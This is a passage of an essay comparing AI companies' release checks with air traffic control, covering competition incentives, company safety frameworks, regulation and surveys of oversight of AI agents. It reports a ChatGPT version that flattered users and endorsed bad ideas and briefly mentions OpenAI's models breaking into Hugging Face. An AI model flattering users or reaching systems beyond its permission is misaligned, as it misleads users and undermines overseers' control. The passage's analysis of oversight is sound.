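Companies can also trust their measurements too much. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Its automated tests looked good and trial users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company admitted that releasing it was the wrong call and said that doubts like these could block a launch in future, even when test results were good. This is a decent argument against letting automated tests approve a release, but not against letting them stop one.

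Any check also depends on the people who run the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Rivals, and who pays

AI companies' main reason for not binding themselves is competition, which a national air traffic provider doesn't face. A small model with invented numbers shows how much competition could explain.

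Suppose a company can release a model now or test it for another month. There is a 1% chance that the extra month would prevent harm costing $100 billion, so skipping it causes $1 billion of harm on average. Courts could make the company pay at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million.

| Situation | Cost to the company of waiting a month | Its expected loss from not waiting | What pays |
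|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals take its customers | $300 million | $100 million | Release now |
| No rivals, so customers wait | $50 million | $100 million | Test for a month |
| Rivals, but it pays for all the harm | $300 million | $1 billion | Test for a month |

The company in the top row gains from a decision that costs everyone else $900 million on average. It would decide differently if it had no rivals or had to pay for the harm. With these numbers, competition affects the decision only because most of the loss falls on outsiders, as it did on a small scale when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A provider of air traffic control has no rivals, and its managers can end up in court, as Skyguide's did after Überlingen. Both facts should make it more willing than an AI company to accept a check it can't waive.

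In practice, most air traffic control providers already face a check that can overrule their staff, because they can't put a tool into service until an outside authority approves it. Officials make that decision, so the check isn't automatic, but the provider's chief executive can't overrule them. The United States is an awkward case because the FAA both runs the service and regulates it. The FAA had no competitor when it extended SMART to the whole country ahead of schedule, so political deadlines can evidently create some of the same pressure to move quickly.

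AI companies can also sometimes pause despite competition. OpenAI paused twice in two months without waiting for anyone else, though it says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. A two-week pause is much easier to accept than a promise to stop until a model is provably safe, which might take years.

Companies say they would accept firmer limits if everybody had them. Anthropic commits to delaying highly capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained the danger. Pausing would put it at little disadvantage in the first case, and in the second its rivals would already have taken on the same burden. But Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and companies guard the information needed to judge that.

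*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a broader proposal that OpenAI made around the start of December. Developers would agree on a series of capability limits, and each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past one. OpenAI didn't specify where the first limit would be or how a company would get past it. The proposal is a better sign than a refusal, but it's easy to offer a limit that depends on several competitors agreeing. If companies turned down a workable shared rule, that would be good evidence that rivalry was never their main objection.

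The law may require automatic checks before companies adopt them voluntarily. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they write the text themselves. If a company included an automatic halt, the halt would become enforceable, which gives companies a reason to leave it out. OpenAI published a separate document for its legal obligations in May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

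### What a purchase shows

Most organisations never have to consider a check on their own leaders, because the tools they buy take decisions from front-line operators and not from the managers who choose the tools. When NATS introduced its spacing tool at Heathrow, controllers lost a rule they had relied on, while managers gave up nothing comparable.

The same split shows up inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, while people still set the research priorities and judged the results. The ratio doesn't measure whether those people would let an agent set the priorities.

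Surveys of organisations have a similar weakness, because they mostly ask managers. In May and June 2025 the research firm Gartner surveyed 360 people in charge of business software at companies with at least 250 employees. Three-quarters were piloting or already using some kind of AI agent, but only 15% were even considering agents that work without human oversight. This looks a lot like a tipping point for organisations, with acceptance dropping once human oversight is removed. The gap may have narrowed since, as agents have improved a great deal.

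The 15% may not reflect a wish to keep authority, either. Managers are responsible for what the software does to customers, but few of them would have done the agent's work themselves. They could want a person to check each action because a regulator expects it or because they want somebody to blame, without minding the loss of control that bothers air traffic controllers.

The consulting firm McKinsey found in a survey of nearly 2,000 people, published in November 2025, that 23% worked for organisations that were expanding their use of AI agents in at least one part of the business. Another 39% worked for organisations that were experimenting with them. These figures include any use of agents, so a bank with one agent that sorts invoices counts as much as a bank that lets agents approve loans.

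An earlier McKinsey survey, published in March 2025, came closer to asking who decides. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed everything it produced before anyone used it, and about as many said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. Organisations that bought similar tools differed widely in how much they checked, so a purchase is weak evidence of how much an organisation lets the tool decide. It is even weaker evidence of whether the employees who used to do the work agreed to the change.
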